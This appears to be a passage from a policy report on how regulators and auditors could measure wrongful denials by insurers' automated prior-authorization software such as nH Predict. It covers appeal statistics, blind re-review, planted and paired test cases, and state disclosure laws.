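The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Combined with the reversal rate they allege, this implies that UnitedHealth reversed 0.18% of its denials. These figures don't show whether the rest were correct. The 0.2% figure is also a poor guide to this case because it comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

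UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and argues that the 90% figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

An overturn rate also doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose nH Predict made 1,000 forecasts, UnitedHealth denied coverage in 100 of those cases, ten patients appealed and nine won. The overturn rate would be 90%, but only nine of the 1,000 forecasts would have been shown to be doubtful. Finding the tool's error rate would require comparing its predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need.

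But 90% is quite plausible as an overturn rate. The HHS inspector general's office (HHS OIG) examined requests for nursing-facility admission at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, and that the insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives a figure of 99.7% for UnitedHealth's own appealed denials.

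These figures are good evidence that something was wrong with the first reviews, but weak evidence against nH Predict. According to UnitedHealth's sworn account, naviHealth's staff stopped running the tool's reports for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period HHS OIG examined. If that is true, the denials had another cause. The figures also exclude stays that an insurer cut short, which are the main complaint in the lawsuit.

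### The inspector general's re-review

The best estimate of wrongful denials comes from an earlier study in which reviewers read the files. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 247 prior authorization denials, after excluding three ineligible cases, that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimated that 13.3% of the insurers' denials that week were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

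A specialist in coding and billing checked each case first. Cases that depended on medical necessity then went to a doctor chosen for the relevant specialty. If that doctor thought the care unnecessary, the denial stood. If the doctor thought it necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before HHS OIG counted the denial as a mistake. Requiring more doctors to find a mistake than to confirm a denial probably made the estimate of mistaken denials too low. The coding specialists also saw the insurer's reasons for the denial, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

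The estimate may also be too high because the study counted several denials in which the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether CMS would have allowed this, because the guidance at the time was too vague. The requests met Medicare's rules, but the insurers may not have broken any rules by refusing them. Such denials have been harder to defend since 2024, when clearer limits on insurers' own criteria took effect.

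AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The approval rate helps show how often patients in general are wrongly denied. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials are wrong, about 0.7% of all requests are wrongly denied. But for a patient who has been denied, or anyone auditing software that recommends denials, the relevant figure is the 13.3% of denials that are wrong.

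The study also shows that appeals miss many wrongful denials. Insurers reversed every appealed denial in the sample where the request had met the rules. But within three months they had reversed only about a fifth of all wrongful denials (an estimated 343 of 1,631), mostly because nobody had appealed the rest.

A rough comparison suggests that about half of the reversals of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials may have corrected a mistake, while the other half may have followed new records or a change of mind. Insurers reversed about 5.7% of these denials on appeal in 2018. In HHS OIG's sample, 2.8% of denials involved requests that met the rules and were later reversed. The two figures come from different years, and the sample is small enough that the true share of reversals that corrected a mistake could be anywhere from a quarter to all of them.

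HHS OIG's 2026 reports don't update the 13.3% estimate, because they count denials and appeals without re-examining the files. CMS reviews samples of denials when it audits insurers, but as of 2022 it did not calculate an error rate from them. The estimate comes from a week sampled more than seven years ago. It also can't be evidence about nH Predict at UnitedHealth, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth the month after that week.

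### How many files an auditor needs

If 1% of an insurer's denials were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain no wrongful denials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who checks 300 denials and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. For a sample of *n* cases with no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. With one mistake in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%. At the $100 per doctor per file assumed earlier, having three doctors read all 300 files would cost $90,000, which is small for a large insurer.

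The limit applies only to the group the auditor sampled. If 15 of the 300 denials were for nursing-facility stays and all 15 were correct, the share of wrongful denials for those stays could still be as high as 18%. An insurer that wants a 1% limit for nursing-facility stays has to check 300 denials of such stays.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every mistake. If they notice only half of the wrongful denials, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the limit at 2%.

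Comparing two periods takes many more files. Suppose an insurer changes its software and the share of denials that are wrongful rises from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an auditor would need to review about 1,140 denials from before the change and as many from after it.

Requiring audit samples to contain no mistakes would be a bad standard. An insurer with a true error rate of only 0.5% would fail 78% of the time with samples of 300. An insurer with a 1% error rate would pass about one audit in 20, so it could repeat the audit until it passed and publish only that result. Insurers should have to register each audit before it begins and report every result.

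### Following a request through the whole process

Even a precise error rate doesn't show what to fix. Suppose 1,000 patients request care they qualify for. The software approves 900 requests and sends the other 100 to a reviewer, marked "criteria not met". Ten of those pass their deadline in the queue, which counts as a denial. The reviewer approves 54 of the remaining 90 and denies 36, so 46 patients are wrongly denied. If five of them appeal and four win, the insurer reports an overturn rate of 80%, and 42 patients go without care.

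More staff might save the ten patients whose deadlines passed. Hiding the recommendation might save some of the 36, and better software would send fewer qualifying patients to the queue. An auditor needs a test for each step and has to expect that an insurer may learn to pass the tests without treating patients any better.

#### Blind re-review

A blind panel of clinicians, like the one suggested for training labels, can also audit a random sample of denials, mixed with some approved requests so that the clinicians can't assume every request was denied. This measures the share of denials that were wrong, regardless of who or what caused the errors.

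An insurer can improve its audit result by keeping bad cases out of the sample, for example by persuading doctors' offices to withdraw weak-looking requests or by recording clinical denials as administrative ones. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from all requests that didn't end in full approval, including those withdrawn, partly approved or left to expire. The insurer also supplies the file, so if it never asked for a therapist's assessment, even an honest re-reviewer may conclude that the denial was right.

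#### Planted cases

An auditor can slip files with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary queue, some with a wrong recommendation attached. The share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects is a direct estimate of *r*. If she corrects 60 of 100, the true figure is probably between 50% and 70%. The auditor has to remove each file before a letter goes out. Each file should be built from a real closed case, because the reviewer will check the file of an obviously invented patient more carefully than usual.

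Planted cases also test whether the system escalates requests when it should. In HHS OIG's 2022 study, a programming mistake stopped one insurer's system from sending certain bills for manual review as intended. The insurer noticed only after the investigators asked for one of the files, and reported that the mistake might have affected 163 other bills. A few planted bills would probably have revealed the mistake sooner.

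The easiest way to pass the test is to know when it is happening. Managers can then tell reviewers to slow down that week, which makes *r* look higher than it usually is. An outside auditor should therefore plant a few cases every month without telling the managers when.

#### Paired files

Auditors can test whether a fact affects the decision by submitting two files that differ only in that fact. In one version of the hip patient's file, she climbs stairs unaided, and in the other she can't get out of bed alone. If both versions lead to a denial, the clinical evidence isn't affecting the outcome. The two versions should go to different reviewers, and the audit should include enough pairs to average out ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

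The auditor can also change a detail in a request that shouldn't affect the decision. In the 2026 study, HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. The two groups may have had different medical needs, so comparing pairs of requests with identical needs but different home addresses would show how much of the gap came from the address.

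An insurer could train its software to handle the facts that auditors usually vary and no others. It could also remove the patient's address from the model's inputs, but the model might still infer it from the referring clinic's name. Auditors should therefore change which facts they test from one audit to the next, and also vary related details such as the clinic's name.

#### Review times and overrides

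Auditors can identify decisions that nobody could have made properly, such as those in Cigna's reported 1.2-second reviews, by checking logs of how long each reviewer had a file open, which pages they viewed and how often they overruled the software. These logs are much less useful for judging slower reviewers, since a doctor can spend ten minutes on a file and still follow a bad recommendation.

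Logs are also the easiest evidence to fake. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it to make the review look longer, and a manager can meet a target for overrides by having her approve 13 days of care where the software suggested 12. The logs should at least separate overrides that gave the patient more care from those that gave less. An auditor can then send more planted cases to the fastest reviewers and to those who almost never disagree with the software.

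#### Changes to thresholds

An insurer should record every change to the confidence threshold for recommending denials, including the date, the reason and who approved it. The auditor can then see whether the insurer has quietly lowered the threshold, for example from 99.5% to 95%, and compare denials, escalations and expired requests before and after each change.

However, the system can become less cautious even if the threshold stays at 99.5%. A new model may report higher confidence on the same files, or a new instruction may make the summaries less favourable to patients. The record should therefore cover models, instructions, coverage criteria and the number of reviewers. Running the same few hundred stored files through the system after each change would show whether its recommendations were different. The auditor should keep those files secret and replace some regularly, so that nobody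 can tune the system to them.

### Who can look

An insurer can run all of these tests on itself, but it has reasons to choose lenient ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs' internal check reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that its inspectors later found deficient. How much outsiders can check depends largely on state law. The table combines the state laws that MACPAC found in force or enacted by December 2025 with the 2026 laws that Silverboard and colleagues describe.

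| State | What insurers or their reviewing companies must do |
|---|---|
| California and Texas | Make automated tools available for audit on request |
| Maryland | The same, and report denials each quarter by type of service, stating whether AI or other software was used |
| Nebraska | Make AI tools available for audit on request, and disclose publicly whether they use AI in prior authorization |
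| Washington | Report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the aid of AI |
| Utah (from January 2027) | Tell the regulator, providers and members whether AI reviews requests |

The inspection powers in California and Texas could support most of the tests above, but only if someone uses them and knows what to request. An inspector who receives the software without the reviewers' logs can't tell whether humans correct its mistakes.

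Insurers submit reports like Maryland's and Washington's without being asked, but the reports count all denials without identifying the wrongful ones. The number of AI-aided denials also depends on what "aid" means. If an AI-written summary counts, an insurer that uses AI to summarise every file will report all its denials as AI-aided, however much or little the software influenced them. If a summary doesn't count, an insurer could report no AI-aided denials even though its reviewers read only the AI summaries. Maryland's commissioner can investigate a significant increase in denials, but that doesn't help with an insurer whose denial rate has always been too high.

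The National Association of Insurance Commissioners is piloting a tool to help state regulators identify how insurers use AI and where it might go wrong. The tool could help states that lack technical staff. Its value for patients will depend on whether examiners use it to obtain case files and test results, or only descriptions of the insurer's policies.

#### Medicaid

MACPAC found that states know little about how their Medicaid insurers use automation. None of the officials it interviewed reported developing measures of how well automated tools perform, and some said they might notice automation only if it visibly changed the denial rate.

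Its Recommendation 2.3 is that CMS explain how states can use their existing oversight, including annual reports and external quality reviews, to monitor automation. Recommendation 2.4 is that states amend their contracts so that insurers disclose where they use automation and how they test and supervise it.

Both are sensible, but neither requires anyone to re-read a denied request. Federal guidance doesn't require external quality reviewers to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate, so they could approve an insurer's written testing protocol without learning how many patients the insurer wrongly refused. A state could go further by requiring a yearly blind re-review in the insurer's contract and choosing the sample itself.

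#### The figures insurers now publish

By March 31, 2026, insurers covered by the CMS rule had to post their 2025 approval rates, denial rates, response times and the share of appeals that succeeded. KFF found the figures hard to locate and compare. Insurers may publish percentages without the underlying counts, so one that reports 0% of appeals approved may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. They also don't have to report services separately, such as nursing-facility stays and knee scans, and the required figures don't show which decisions involved software.

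Some of the public data may improve. In July 2026, CMS issued a new template in which it "expected" insurers to supply the counts, and a proposed rule would require them to do so. A bill in Congress would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. CMS expects to require Medicare Advantage data by type of service from 2027, though KFF thinks the results will take several years to appear. No comparable public data exist for private employers' self-funded plans.

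More detailed figures can lead regulators to act. After Massachusetts made insurers submit data by type of service in 2025, the state banned prior authorization for several kinds of in-network care, including some that insurers had almost always approved. But even with perfect counts of denials and appeals, regulators would not know what share of denials were wrongful. HHS OIG recommends that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. These records would give auditors a complete list from which to draw random samples.

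#### Trade secrets

Patient advocates told MACPAC that insurers and their contractors often cite intellectual property to stop them from examining automated tools. In the Minnesota case, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff refused requests for nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. The company denies the allegation.

The objection has some merit when outsiders want source code. A vendor that spent years building a model could lose business if a competitor copied it. Publishing the exact rules could also change what doctors write. If doctors knew that "cannot walk 50 metres" triggered an approval, the phrase would appear in more notes.

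It is a poor reason to refuse an audit, though. Auditors can do these tests without the source code. Blind re-review requires only the patients' files and the insurer's decisions, and planted or paired cases require only a way to submit requests and record the results. An auditor checking threshold changes would need to see some confidential settings, but a regulator can inspect them without publishing them. A patient's own report is even easier to disclose. Telling the hip patient that the software predicted 12 days would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, and it would give her surgeon something specific to dispute.
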